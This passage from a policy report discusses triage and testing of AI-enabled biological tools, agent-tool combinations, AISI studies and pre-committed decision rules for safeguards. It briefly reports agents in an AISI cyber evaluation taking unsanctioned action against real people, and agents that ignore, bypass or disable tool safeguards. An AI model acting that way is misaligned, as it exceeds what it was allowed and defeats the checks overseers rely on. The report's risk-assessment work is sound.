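1. Assessors review the scientific literature and consult experts on a broad range of tool types.
2. They pick out the types that seem most dangerous.
3. If the literature and the experts cannot provide enough information for a decision about one of these types, specialists probe the tools directly for harmful capabilities.
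4. What the specialists find helps them design automated tests, which assessors can repeat on later tools.

The third step uses the idea of value of information, since testers run full tests only where evidence that is easier to gather leaves a decision open. Smith and colleagues also consider the danger of the test itself. To check whether a tool can complete a step towards a weapon, testers may have to work out how to do it, and someone could steal or misuse what they produce.

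Studies outside biology can also do harm. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The chance that a study does harm should count against it.

The Centre and RAND Europe later carried out this kind of triage on a large scale. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 to assess more closely. They scored each of the 57 on its potential for misuse and on its maturity and availability. They recommended action for 23 percent, or about 13 tools, and judged it worth considering for another 26 percent.

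Narrowing 1,131 tools to 13 makes in-depth testing practical, but the short list may leave out dangerous tools. The 57 were meant to cover a variety of tasks and designs, so some of the other 310 possible frontier tools could be just as risky as those near the top. If 23 percent of all 367 deserved action, that would be about 84 tools. The list also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Zakaria describes plans for an observatory that would repeat the search and scoring.

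Over 60 percent of the tools in the top group were open source. Testing such a tool comes too late to affect its release, because nobody can recall the copies. The test is still worth running if it could change something else, such as how DNA synthesis companies screen orders or whether the developers publish the next version. Otherwise, the money would be better spent testing a tool that is not yet public.

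### Agents that use the tools

Scoring tools one at a time has another weakness. Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that are not apparent when testers examine each alone. An agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs and interpret the output, so a novice may be able to use a tool that previously required expertise. An agent that combines several tools could also help skilled users produce something more dangerous than existing threats.

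Some early evidence supports the first concern. The brief cites evaluations in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level, and experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

The Forum wants evaluations that cover agents and tools in combination, more research on how they interact, monitoring of the agent's actions as well as its conversation, and closer coordination between agent and tool developers. Evaluating combinations would quickly become unmanageable without triage. Five agents and 57 tools make 285 pairs, and if each agent can use two tools together, there are 7,980 combinations. Assessors could begin with the steps that would-be attackers find hardest and test only the combinations that might remove one of those steps.

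One of two studies on biological tools that AISI published on 26 October examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training could undo it in some cases. Developers who rely on filtering when they publish a model's weights should test whether the protection survives further training.

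In the other study, AISI tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information about it. If they can, keeping the tool behind a login protects much less than it seems to, and the developer also has to consider what to include in the paper.

### What AISI gave priority to in October 2026

Many of the studies above test finished models, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, gives priority to the development stage. It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to work with developers on new technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards. In September, the British prime minister committed the government to work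 towards such standards for the most capable systems.

This emphasis fits the incidents of 2026, several of which involved models in testing or training. It also favors starting with propensity tests, checks on monitoring and incident records, which can all find problems while a model is still in training, whereas an uplift trial usually begins too late. But better development practices will not show how many people would attempt a biological attack or how much a model would help them, so AISI's priorities are a better guide for work on agents than for work on misuse.

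AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements, and it could not easily do so because it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In October it was again testing the latest models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

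### Research as a reason for delay

Calls for more research can be a way to avoid acting. A company that does not want to pay for safeguards can fund a trial, say it takes the question seriously, and ask everyone to wait for the result. It can prolong the delay by funding another trial if the result is ambiguous or the model is obsolete by then.

The worked example shows why a trial's value does not by itself justify waiting. The developer still has to choose whether to have safeguards while the trial runs. Adding them for the year costs 10, while leaving them out has an expected cost of 20. The extra 10 is more than the 5.8 that even the better trial is worth, so waiting for the evidence without safeguards is a bad choice here.

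The same reasoning does not justify every precaution. If the chance of danger were 2 percent instead of 20, the expected loss from omitting the safeguards would be only 2, and the developer could reasonably leave them out in the meantime. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that are worth taking whether the chance of danger is high or low. They are unsure whether governments should slow AI research down, but favour preparing for it with steps that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. If slowing down becomes necessary, they want thresholds to be specified beforehand and a response to follow when a developer exceeds them.

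A developer or regulator can tie a study to a decision in much the same way, by publishing a rule such as this one before the study begins: "The safeguards stay in place during the trial. We will remove them if, by 1 September 2027, the trial has shown with 95 percent confidence that the model adds less than 5 percentage points to novices' success rate. Otherwise they stay." The last sentence matters most because it keeps the safeguards in place if the result is ambiguous, the trial is abandoned or the report is late. A company that wants to drop its safeguards then has a reason to make the trial large and finish it on time.

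In October 2023 the British government suggested that companies set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and what level of dangerous capability would lead them to slow or pause their work (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). OpenAI now ties some of its evidence to decisions by stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. The company says that its requirements slow releases, so in this case the product is delayed rather than the safeguards. However, OpenAI carries out the reviews itself.

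A rule fixed in advance can also turn out to be wrong. A trial might meet the 5-point limit overall but show very large uplift for a few participants, a possibility nobody had thought to include in the rule. The developer should then be free to keep its safeguards. To remove them before the rule allows, it should have to publish its reasons and persuade someone who does not profit from the release.
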